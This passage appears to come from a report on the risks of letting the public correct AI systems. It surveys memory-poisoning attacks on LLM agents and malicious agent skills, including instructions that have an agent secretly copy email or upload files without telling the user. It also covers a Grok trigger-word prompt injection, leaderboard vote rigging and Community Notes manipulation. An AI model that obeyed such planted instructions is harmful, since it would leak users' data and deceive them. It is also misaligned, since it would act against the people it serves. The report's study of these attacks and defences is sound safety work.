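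Storing other memories can make an agent less likely to act on a malicious one. In tests where the agent had first stored about 50 ordinary conversations, it followed the malicious instruction in at most 5% of later tasks, and never did so with one system, Letta. With another system, Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of test runs, and a single success could cause harm if the task was to fill a prescription.

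Deleting the original entry may not solve the problem, because an agent that acts on a false memory can write a new memory about what it did. With the refined attacks on a system called A-MEM, 63% of the later retrievals of the instruction included memories written this way. To withdraw a false dose, a developer would have to search for everything the agent later wrote based on it.

A model's existing knowledge also affects whether planted information lasts. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports tests on 20 models, which tended to correct planted facts that contradicted what they already knew but kept planted preferences and personas. If that holds more widely, a model might correct a false dosage for aspirin but keep one for a rare medicine it has learned little about.

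### One user's correction in another user's answer

An agent's memory becomes a public correction system when many people share it. *SMSR* (2026) points out that one user's conversations can then affect the answers all later users receive. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced an attack of this kind, called MINJA. The attacker has no direct access to the memory and only asks the agent questions, worded so that the agent itself saves a misleading record. According to *SMSR*, the agents saved such records about 98% of the time. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that 76.8% of the attacks then achieved their aim.

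A shared memory can cause errors even when nobody attacks it. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about hospital records by writing database queries. It saves each question with its solution and reuses the solution when a similar question arrives. In their example, one user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves that definition and applies it, without warning, when a later user asks the same question but means the previous calendar year.

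The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, all reasonable for the person who introduced them. Some redefined a term, and others rounded figures or prescribed a way of counting. The researchers then gave the agent related tasks from other users, using only tasks it had got right without the conventions. On two hospital datasets and a simulated office chat, the conventions changed the results of 57% to 71% of these runs. The researchers picked pairs of tasks that were likely to interfere, so the figures do not measure how often this would happen in normal use. They do show that the agent rarely checked whether one person's rule applied to another person.

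Most of the failures were invisible to the user. In the simpler hospital dataset, 98% of them were confident wrong answers. In the more complicated one, 41% produced no answer, usually because the borrowed query broke. These failures are less dangerous because the user knows that something is wrong.

As a defence, the researchers had a language model rewrite each interaction before the agent saved it, removing personal preferences and local rules. This cut the share of affected runs from 57% to 6% in the office chat, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% in the two hospital datasets. The rewriting removed the sentence that explained a convention but left the saved database query, which still applied it. Rules about the overall method of a query were the hardest to remove because they were spread over the whole query.

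Saved procedures may be particularly risky to share. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks on an agent's current conversation, its memory and its reusable skills, and found that the skills were the most vulnerable overall. This suggests that a stored formula for calculating doses of drug X by weight needs closer inspection than a stored sentence about the dose.

Separate memories for each user would stop one person's convention from reaching another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments on a related problem, private data leaking between users, in which either splitting the store or checking who owned each entry blocked the leak. But separate memories would also keep the nurse's true correction from reaching anyone else. A developer who wants public corrections has to share some entries between users, and therefore must record the conditions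 under which each one is valid.

### Filters that block good requests

An attacker may prefer to make the assistant useless on a subject. Zhang, Xiong and Mao showed in 2024 that a short, innocent-looking piece of text could cause Llama Guard 3, a filter Meta publishes for detecting unsafe conversations, to block more than 97% of safe requests. The attacker had to get the text into other people's prompts, for instance through compromised software. Also in 2024, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov showed that a single document planted in a database an assistant consults could make the assistant refuse to answer a question the attacker chose. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work in which poisoned training examples taught a model to refuse too much.

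None of these experiments involved a filter that learns from public reports. The nearest precedent comes from network security in the 2000s, when researchers built systems that automatically generated rules for blocking computer worms. Such a system collected suspicious connections, identified character patterns they shared, and blocked all traffic containing those patterns.

In 2006, Chung and Mok described what they called an allergy attack, in which a system that learns to block worms does harm through its own reaction. The attacker sends connections that look like a worm but also contain a pattern from ordinary traffic, such as part of the address of a popular page. The system learns to block that pattern, and legitimate visitors can no longer reach the page.

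In a second paper, in 2007, Chung and Mok argued that testing every new rule against a collection of normal traffic is not enough protection. Normal traffic changes, so an attacker can choose a pattern that is absent from the collection today but will be common later. In their experiments and analysis, two improved attacks would have blocked between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google.

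A filter for an AI assistant could learn to block safe answers in the same way. Suppose people can report dangerous answers, and software builds a blocking rule from what the reported answers have in common. An attacker could submit many genuinely dangerous answers that all contain the phrase "maximum daily dose". Every report would be accurate, so a fact-checker would accept them all, but the resulting rule would block warnings that patients need. Reviewers would have to examine the rule and estimate what else it blocks. Careless reporters could cause the same failure if most of their reports came from one kind of question.

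### Checks that researchers have tested

The simplest check is a regression test, a fixed set of questions whose answers should stay the same after a fix. How well it works depends on the number of questions and on where they come from. If a fix wrongly changes a share f of the questions that the test samples from, then n random questions will miss the damage with probability

$$(1-f)^n$$

If a fix affects 1% of questions, a test of 100 questions misses the effect 37% of the time, and a test of 300 misses it 5% of the time. If the fix affects one question in a million, as a stealth edit easily could, even a test of 10,000 questions misses the effect 99% of the time. A test is more likely to detect the effect if its questions closely resemble the corrected one, like the "hard out-of-scope inputs" that Mitchell's group used. The allergy attacks are a reason to keep adding recent questions,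 since an attacker may target something the old ones don't cover.

Another approach is to judge whether a submission looks trustworthy. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested a filter in which a model gave each new memory a trust score. In one experiment, the filter kept out all the poisoned memories, but it was so strict that the agent might have lost much of the benefit of having a memory. In another, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter could not distinguish true statements from lies when both were stated confidently.

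A check on a submission's source is harder to fool than a check on its content. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* proposes setting the trust in an entry to the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its content. If an anonymous account has a source score of 0.2, a polished false claim with a content score of 0.95 gets a trust score of 0.2. The system also carries the low score forward when it summarises the claim or combines it with others. Like other forms of reputation, this method holds back honest newcomers and can let through a trusted nurse's mistakes.

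Checking entries one at a time can also miss harm. *MemPoison* (2026) found that some harm appears only when a system retrieves several plausible entries together, or when a later question activates one. For instance, one entry might give the dose of drug X as two tablets and another might describe a tablet of unusual strength. A reviewer could reasonably approve each without foreseeing the overdose. Comparing entries doesn't always help either. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one defence of this type compares lines of reasoning, which a memory of plain facts does not contain.

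*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing protections against malicious instructions in documents did not cover memory poisoning. It also found that agents which save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. A developer can therefore lower the risk by having the agent store less, though this makes it somewhat less useful.

If a false edit has already changed the model's weights, an investigator can look for traces of it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* reports a method that recovered the new answer in an edited fact from the altered weights alone, with up to 99% accuracy. Mao and colleagues are less optimistic about detection in general because, although their classifier recognised edits made with ROME and MEMIT well, such classifiers need training on each editing method and perform poorly on methods outside their training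 data.

Methods for removing edits have also improved. The method in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* undid up to 94% of edits without any information about them, but removing every edit also removes the good ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to undo only chosen edits. Its method breaks the edited matrix into its strongest components and weakens the entries that matter most for the unwanted facts. In one test with ROME on a small model, GPT2-XL, 74% of the edits meant to be kept survived, compared with 21% after blanket removal. Someone must identify the bad edits first, and the method works best when there are not too many.

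These repairs matter most to people who have downloaded an edited model and have no clean copy. A developer who keeps the original weights and a log of accepted edits can more easily reload the weights and reapply every edit except the false one.

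## Tests of agreement mechanisms: Community Notes and model leaderboards

In most experiments on edits and memories, the attacker did not have to persuade anyone to accept a bad fix. The best evidence of how hard it would be to persuade people comes from Community Notes, a public fact-checking programme on the social network X, formerly Twitter. It began in January 2021, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Contributors write short notes on posts they find misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. When a note's score passes a fixed threshold, X shows it beneath the post.

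Community Notes is closer to a binding fix than to rating feedback, because public agreement triggers a predetermined outcome. It also uses bridging, which means a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Facebook, Instagram and Threads have adopted the same method in the United States. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors on these platforms need an account more than six months old and must submit ten ratings before their ratings count.

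### How bridging scores a note

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the core of the method as a formula that predicts how user u will rate note n, where 1 is helpful, 0.5 is somewhat helpful and 0 is not helpful:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- μ is the general level of ratings across all users and notes.
- i_u is the user's generosity, or tendency to rate notes higher or lower than other people do.
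- f_u is the user's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness score, the support that the other terms cannot explain.

X normally shows a note only if i_n is above 0.40. The software doesn't take anyone's politics as an input. It calculates the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty for large values, and the resulting viewpoint usually corresponds to political orientation. The penalty is five times heavier on i_n than on f_n, so the software attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible.

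Suppose a post on X gives the wrong dose of a drug, and contributors propose two notes to correct it. Each note gets 100 ratings, 90 of them "helpful". The raters are all equally generous and belong to two camps, with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5. The notes differ only in how much of their support comes from each camp.

| | "Helpful" ratings from the +0.5 camp | "Helpful" ratings from the −0.5 camp | Slant f_n | Score i_n | Shown? |
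|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.19 | No |
| Two-sided note | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0 | 0.49 | Yes |

In X's data, μ and the average i_u are both about 0.17. Subtracting both leaves 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 for a "helpful" rating and −0.34 for a "not helpful" one. If the raters' numbers stay fixed, the note's own terms, f_n and i_n, can be found by fitting a straight line to these remainders, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The slope is f_n, and the height at viewpoint zero is i_n.

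For the one-sided note, the line rises from −0.34 in one camp to 0.66 in the other. Its value at the midpoint is 0.16, which the penalty raises to 0.19. For the two-sided note, both camps average 0.56, so the line is flat, and the penalty lowers it to 0.49. A simple majority vote would have accepted both notes. If the −0.5 camp did not vote, the one-sided note would reach only 0.28, however many supporters it had in the other camp.

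### Keeping helpful notes hidden

Requiring support from both sides also makes it easier to block a good note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how easy this is by running X's published code on simulated notes and raters. In a simulation, the researchers decide which notes are helpful, which nobody can say for certain about real notes.

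In an initial check, 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm published all but 1.3% of the helpful ones. Real raters see only a small fraction of the notes, so the main simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as on X. Under most of the conditions tested, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished, even though every rater was honest. When raters differed widely in generosity, the figure exceeded 80%. When the notes were polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful.

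The researchers then added bad raters, who acted independently and rated unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their verdict on helpful ones. Once about 12% of all raters did this every time, every note the system published was unhelpful. That share was the algorithm's breakdown point in this test, compared with 50% for a median.

A filter in the algorithm should have prevented this by removing raters unless at least two thirds of their ratings matched the algorithm's final decisions on the notes. The filter caught most bad raters while they were few. At about 12%, they had enough votes to change the decisions, so their ratings began to match and the filter no longer caught them. Reputation systems that judge people against a majority have the same weakness, but here the attackers were far from a majority.

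In another test, bad raters censored one side by coordinating to mark down only the helpful notes with a particular slant. The effect became noticeable when they made up about 5% of raters, and at about 20% they blocked every helpful note with that slant. The algorithm went from publishing around 20% of the targeted group's notes to around 1%, while notes with the opposite slant were hardly affected. When the honest raters were polarised or chose notes mainly from one side, as few as 5% bad raters could block 90% of the targeted notes.

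These percentages apply to raters across the whole system. X's data included about 1.15 million raters in mid-2025, so 12% would be almost 140,000 people. But somebody who wants to hide a single note only has to influence the people rating that note, and some users have tried. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note correcting one of the channel's posts on X. The note had already appeared, and it lost its "helpful" status after about a day. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

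*The trust-consensus paradox*, a study by the research organisation ISD (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), reports a faster case. An influencer who had called Hurricane Milton "manufactured" asked more than 100,000 followers to vote against a note. "Not helpful" ratings surged within an hour, and the note later disappeared. Neither case proves that the appeal caused the removal, since a visible note also attracts other raters. The study found no strong evidence of effective manipulation by foreign governments.

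### Getting weak notes published

Selvam's group studied the opposite problem, an attacker who wants X to show a note that does not deserve it. Under bridging, the attacker's accounts must appear to disagree with one another. The software infers each account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so an attacker can have the accounts rate earlier notes in ways that place them in different camps. When they all then support the same note, the formula counts this as agreement between opponents.

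The researchers tested this in a simulation built on X's data, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They counted how many extra ratings would push each recent note's score above 0.40. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median of 0.24, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten more. Notes with higher scores were easier to push over the threshold. Up to 31.6% of all notes below 0.40 needed fewer than ten extra ratings, but no note below −0.05 did.

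The 10.7% figure assumes that the attacker can place accounts anywhere between −1 and +1 on the viewpoint scale. In the researchers' simulation, 100 accounts reached only −0.4 to 0.4, and the figure for that range was 7.0%. "Lower-quality" means only that a note had a low score. Some of these notes were presumably accurate but disliked by one camp, so the study does not measure how often a false note could get through.

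Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" vote can raise a note's score. In the simplified calculation above, a note scores 0.28 if 20 people with a viewpoint of −0.5 all rate it as helpful. If somebody further out on the same side, at −1, then rates it as not helpful, the note seems less attractive to the extreme end of that side. The line becomes flatter, and its height at zero, which is the note's score, rises to 0.42, above the threshold.

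X would not show this note, because it also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The study left out this and other protections to test the core formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly vote together, so a reused group becomes easier to detect with each note it supports. It also checks whether a note would still pass without the most active 0.1% of raters. The figures therefore describe the formula's weaknesses and do not estimate how often attacks on X succeed.

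Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern there. They have an interest in showing that the system is safe, but they can also change it. The study's estimate is that raising one vulnerable note above the threshold would cost about $30, nearly all of it for the phone plans that ten accounts need. This is close to the $25 cost of five bought approvals in the earlier invented example.

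Their remedy, which X has adopted, is to calculate a second score using only ratings that X asked contributors to give. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X does not show the note. As with randomly assigned reviewers, attackers can no longer choose which notes their accounts will decide. If X asked 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of roughly $3,000. The researchers estimated this figure with a cost model rather than by attacking the new filter.

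The two studies measure different failures, so neither result contradicts the other. The bad raters in Truong's simulation never promoted an unhelpful note, and the share of unhelpful notes published barely changed. Selvam's main test started with notes below the threshold and measured how easily an attacker could lift them over it. The numbers also have different bases, since Truong's 12% is a share of all raters and Selvam's "fewer than ten" is a number of ratings on one note.

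Suppression would leave the assistant's existing answer about drug X in place, even if it was wrong. False acceptance would give everyone who asked a new wrong answer. A developer can make one of these errors less likely by making the other more likely. For example, Community Notes raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 when many raters report problems with a note, such as unreliable sources. At 0.50, the two-sided note about drug X would fail too, although 90% of each camp found it helpful.

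### Giving better raters more influence

Some defences might reduce both kinds of failure. Community Notes adjusts for each rater's generosity and viewpoint, then gives every rater equal weight when it scores a note. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose giving more weight to people whose past ratings matched the quality of notes, which the system estimates from everyone's ratings. This resembles Dawid and Skene's method but first removes the effect of viewpoint, because otherwise a loyal member of the larger camp could look like an accurate rater.

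Goyal and colleagues also point out that the software assigns users a viewpoint near zero until they have rated many notes. It therefore treats a new account as a neutral judge, the kind whose ratings most affect a note's score, even though the account's actual viewpoint is unknown.

They tested their method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. It needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the existing formula to reach the same accuracy, which should help good notes appear sooner. However, they measured each method's accuracy against that method's own later estimates, so a method that settled quickly on the wrong score would also do well.

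In simulated attacks, groups of 10 to 80 established raters gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The new method reduced the resulting distortion by only 8% to 39%. The attackers' good records protected them, so Goyal and colleagues suggest that future versions give more weight to recent behaviour.

### Rigging a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is an example of public voting without bridging. Visitors to the website type a question, receive answers from two unnamed language models and choose the better answer. The site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. A high rank is valuable publicity, so companies have a reason to cheat. The main obstacle to cheating is that voters learn the models' names only after voting.

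Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this anonymity is weak. Models have recognisable habits of wording, and a simple program that counted words could identify most of the models they tested with about 95% accuracy. They then added rigged votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard, with an attacker who voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared.

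| Change in the chosen model's rank | Rigged votes | Conversations needed to cast them |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Low-ranked models were easier to move on the leaderboard because fewer people had voted on them. Any particular model appears in only a small fraction of the contests, so an attacker needs many more conversations than votes to move it. Those extra conversations give the site a chance to notice the attacker.

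Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can use almost every contest to raise a chosen model's ranking, including contests in which it doesn't appear. This works because the Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together. If model A has often beaten model B, a vote that makes B look stronger also makes A look stronger. In a simulation with about 1.7 million historical votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker concentrated on contests that included it.

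In this test, the attacker needed an average of about 2,000 votes to raise a model by one place. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, which is plausible where neighbouring models have almost equal scores. The attacker also knew every model's name, which made the attack easier. In a more realistic version with 25 models and about 23,000 historical votes, the stronger of the researchers' two methods gained five places on average.

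Neither group rigged the real site, and both either worked with Chatbot Arena or warned it before publishing. Chatbot Arena told Huang's group that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. It already limited how often people could vote and tried to block bots. While working with Huang's group, it began adding logins and more tests to check that visitors are human.

Such measures make an attack more expensive. Attempts to recognise dishonest votes were less reliable. Huang's group compared each user's votes with the pattern expected from ordinary voters. This caught attackers who voted at random when their own model was absent, but not those who voted according to the public ranking. The site could publish a slightly altered ranking so that anyone who copied it would stand out, but this would give honest readers less accurate information.

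Min's group had similar results. Suspending accounts that kept making the same choice removed about 80% of the gains from the crudest strategy. An attacker who mixed in some normal votes reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gains. The group also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results, but their best attacks still gained more than six places on average. This defence would be particularly unsuitable for public corrections, because a correction is meant to contradict the existing answer.

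### What agreement could do for an AI system

If a developer used bridging to decide which fixes to accept, many good fixes would arrive late. De la Fuente and colleagues found that half of the published notes in their sample appeared more than 15.6 hours after the post. If an assistant was already giving the wrong dose of drug X, a 15.6-hour wait for a correct fix would lead to about 13 injuries at the rates in the earlier invented example.

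Other fixes would never take effect. In the data that Selvam's group used, 88.1% of notes were still waiting for more ratings and only 7.9% had "helpful" status. Some of the waiting notes clearly should appear, though many may not. Among the 25 proposed notes with the most votes, the ISD researchers judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and within X's standards, but X had published only two of those. Coverage of two hurricanes in 2024 was also poor, with a visible note on only five of 50 widely seen posts that made false or harmful claims about them.

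Rare topics are harder still, because a system can recognise agreement between opponents only if both sides vote and have voted often enough before to reveal their viewpoints. The simulation by Truong's group included only notes with at least five ratings, and Selvam's 10.7% applies to notes with at least ten, so the two studies provide little evidence about corrections that almost nobody reviews. If only three nurses know enough about a rare medicine to correct an answer about its dose, a rule that requires four supporters on each side will reject their correction. Relaxing the rule would let an attacker succeed with fewer accounts. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would not help much either, because hardly any of them would know the dose.

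Bridging corrects for the bias that divides people but not for the mistakes they share, so both camps can agree and still be wrong. If 90% of each camp believed a false dose, for instance because everyone had read the same misprinted leaflet, the software would give it a score of 0.49, the same as the two-sided note. A correct statement about a vaccine could get 0.19 because one camp rejects it.

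Which disagreement the software measures also matters. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) quotes X's reason for using a single viewpoint number, "to avoid overfitting", which means mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. Selvam and colleagues add that extra dimensions might pick up differences in taste, such as a liking for humour. One dimension may be enough for political posts, but a dispute about a drug might divide hospital nurses from pharmacists, and a scale based on politics would miss that split. Support from the left and the right would then look like broad agreement even if every supporter was a nurse.

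A mistaken fix could also be harder to notice than a mistaken note. A note appears beside the original post, usually with a link to a source, so readers can compare the note with the post. Because the note is prominent, more people rate it, and their ratings can remove it. A binding fix changes the assistant's answer, and a patient who asks about drug X may never learn that the public influenced it.

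X and Meta both lock a note's status after two weeks. If an AI developer copied that rule, a false dose that survived for two weeks would become permanent. Meta lets someone whose post receives a note ask for different contributors to review it, and that person has a strong reason to check the note. To catch a false correction about drug X, the developer would need to notify someone in a similar position, such as the drug's manufacturer or a hospital pharmacist, whenever the answer changes.

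## Incidents in AI systems that took corrections

Companies have had to withdraw several bad rules and rewards from AI systems in public use. These incidents give some idea of how long a false dose of drug X might go uncorrected, although none is known to have involved an anonymous person using an official correction tool to change an assistant's answer for everyone else. Instructions that the systems had to follow were usually written by an employee or by the publisher of an add-on that users chose to install, though Bing Translator may be an exception.

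### Bing Translator

Microsoft let Bing Translator users suggest alternative translations. If many people, usually more than 1,000, suggested the same one, the software automatically listed it as the preferred answer, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft slammed for Bing's translation of Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*.

In late August 2016, Bing was translating "Daesh", the Arabic acronym for Islamic State, as "Saudi Arabia". Social media users spotted the error, and many Saudis called for a boycott. Microsoft's product team fixed it "within hours of learning about it", according to a spokesperson quoted in The Independent's *Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*. The Independent does not report how long the translation had been wrong.

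The cause is also uncertain. The Independent attributed the error to users' suggestions, but Mamdouh Najjar, a Microsoft vice president in Saudi Arabia, told another outlet only that they could have caused it. After the repair he wrote that there were many possible causes and that Microsoft was still looking into them. Translation software can make this sort of mistake without anyone voting for it. In January that year, Google Translate had turned the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into "Mordor", the land of evil in Tolkien's novels. Google explained that its software looks for patterns in hundreds of millions of documents, so a joke that enough people repeat online might become a translation.

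If suggestions were the cause, the weakness was the fixed threshold. At the hypothetical $5 per vote used earlier, reaching it would cost about $5,000, no matter how many people were satisfied with the correct translation.

### Grok's instructions

Only xAI's staff could change the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on X, and a change took effect in every conversation that used the prompt. In February 2025, an employee added an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Grok then briefly stopped using such sources.

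Users found the line because xAI had left the prompt public. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the company removed it immediately after people pointed it out. He said the employee was "pushing a change to the prompt that they thought would help" and had not asked anyone to confirm it. If so, this was a careless correction. The wording was also much too broad, because it excluded sources for their conclusion, whether or not that conclusion was true. An instruction to ignore every source that reports a death from drug X would have the same fault.

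Somebody changed Grok's prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. Grok began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim, into answers on unrelated subjects. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then brought up attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The Decoder (2025) describes a similar reply to a question about a picture of a dog.

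People noticed quickly because the replies were public and obviously out of place. 404 Media says the behaviour lasted a few hours. xAI did not name the person responsible or publish the exact change, and VentureBeat could not tell whether it was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's statement or a failed experiment. The incident therefore can't be classified as careless or adversarial, but it shows that an instruction about one topic can affect answers about many others.

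xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July 2025, Grok nevertheless produced antisemitic posts and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, read the published prompts and guessed that a line about "politically incorrect" claims was to blame. xAI tested the instructions experimentally and blamed different lines, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That line was missing from the prompts xAI had published. An outsider checking the published version could not have found it.

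Another instruction that xAI blamed was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply. A reviewer might easily approve this to make replies more natural, but in a hateful discussion it led Grok to produce more hate. Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who objected to blaming a prompt update because, he argued, a small prompt change could not make other companies' models behave like this. If he is right, the same careless instruction would do less damage to a model with better safety training.

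The public could also influence Grok without submitting a correction. Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". xAI added a rule against trusting outside sources about Grok's identity, and later had to add "even when asked" to it.

In February 2025, Willison described a more deliberate example. A user named Fabian Stelzer had noted that anyone could post a made-up word on X with an instruction, and Grok would follow the instruction when somebody else used the word. In the example, the word "FriedGangliaPartyTrap" made Grok write a haiku praising a particular AI product, and Willison confirmed that it worked. This came close to letting an anonymous person make a binding fix to a major assistant, although it affected only people who typed the word.

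### Instruction files for AI agents

AI agents can learn new tasks from skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with programs attached. People share them through public registries such as ClawHub, which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw. In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, and no registry tied publications to a verified identity, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

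A skill has no effect until somebody installs it. The agent then reads the skill's instructions whenever it uses the skill, and it can run programs with the user's permissions. A skill therefore resembles a binding fix, except that it applies only to people who chose to install it. If someone added a false drug dose to a shared assistant, it would reach patients who had made no such choice.

Most of the known malicious skills were designed to steal data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, describe an email skill with instructions for the agent to send the attacker hidden copies of messages without asking or telling the user. Another was a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for editing presentations. Three lines added to the original 484 instructed the agent to run a "backup" program, which uploaded the user's file to a stranger's server. Of the 632 vulnerabilities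 the researchers found in malicious skills, 84.2% were in the written instructions, so an attacker could do most of this without knowing how to program.

Counts of malicious skills vary widely. The security company Koi (2026) found its first 341 with the help of an OpenClaw bot that one of its researchers had set up. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program that traces how instructions and code work together, then ran and read the suspicious skills to check them.

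| Count | Registry | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | Two registries other than ClawHub | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, early February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, mid-February 2026 | ClawHub | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, October 2026 | ClawHub | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |

Part of the difference comes from timing. Attackers flooded ClawHub when it was small, and by 5 February twelve accounts had published at least 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them from one account. Researchers also count differently. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills, counted copies separately if they appeared under new names or authors. Liu's group counted a skill only if it had misbehaved in a test and two reviewers agreed it was malicious. They call their figure a lower bound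 because some skills misbehave only after a trigger that a one-minute test would miss.

Much larger figures usually come from automatic labels. In *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026), more than 30% of the 26,502 skills carried a "suspicious" or "malicious" label from the platform's own signals. Xiong and Zhang (2026) show in *After the Party* that such a label may mean little. One of ClawHub's scanners, which uses a language model, had marked 22,862 skills as suspicious and only one as malicious.

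Honest authors also put users at risk. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and confirmed that 315 had a flaw that could let outside text run as a command. For example, a travel skill might tell the agent to copy a city's name from a web page into a command. If the page has a command in place of the name, the computer may run it.

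When Li and colleagues tested 22 of these flaws in isolation, they could exploit 21. They then had a live agent run 200 skills that their scanner had flagged. The planted command ran in 48.5% of them, but almost always because of how the agent launched the skill. It reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5%. The 315 flawed skills are 0.65% of the registry, not far below the 0.95% that Zhao's group found to be malicious. The two studies used different snapshots, and Li's covered only some kinds of mistake, so they do not show whether careless or malicious authors are more dangerous.

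Researchers found most of these problems by scanning the registries. Users had little evidence of them, since malicious skills often hid what they were doing and few people left reviews. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June 2026 had neither a star nor a comment. Attackers had also inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones. During the study, ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments, which removed one way for users to warn each other.

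Automatic checks missed a lot. Three scanners covered 61,990 of the ClawHub listings and disagreed about 23,702 of them. Xiong and Zhang had people judge a sample from 276 listings, and estimated that the best scanner caught 61% of the listings that deserved a closer look and the worst caught 22%. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already used security checks.

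According to Liu and colleagues, malicious skills went undetected for three months. The registries then removed all 157 that the team reported, 147 of them before the team submitted its paper. Removing an entry from a registry does not remove copies elsewhere. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes an attacker who had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular skills since July. By 26 November the original account was gone, but 487 public code repositories still contained the malicious files, and 413 of those were copies that other accounts had made. A registry still listed one of the skills, with passing marks from three security audits.

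### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that anyone could talk to on Twitter. Tay was supposed to learn language from those conversations, so an ordinary message could affect what it later told other people. Microsoft had tested it with varied groups of users and prepared filters against abuse.

Within 24 hours, users had drawn Tay into offensive conversations, and it was posting racist and sexist messages. Many of these users came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, according to Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Microsoft called it a coordinated attack by "a subset of people". The messages were public, so finding them took no investigation. Microsoft ended the harm by taking Tay offline, without repairing the chatbot. It had first deleted the worst messages, and the shutdown came less than 16 hours after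 the launch, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

Microsoft never explained how the attack on its chatbot Tay worked, although people often cite it as proof that the public can corrupt a system that learns. According to PCWorld, many believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it both repeated the phrase and learned it. If Tay only repeated phrases, it was following instructions, and what users wrote need not have changed later conversations. The experiments on poisoned ratings are better evidence about learning because the researchers measured the model before and after training.

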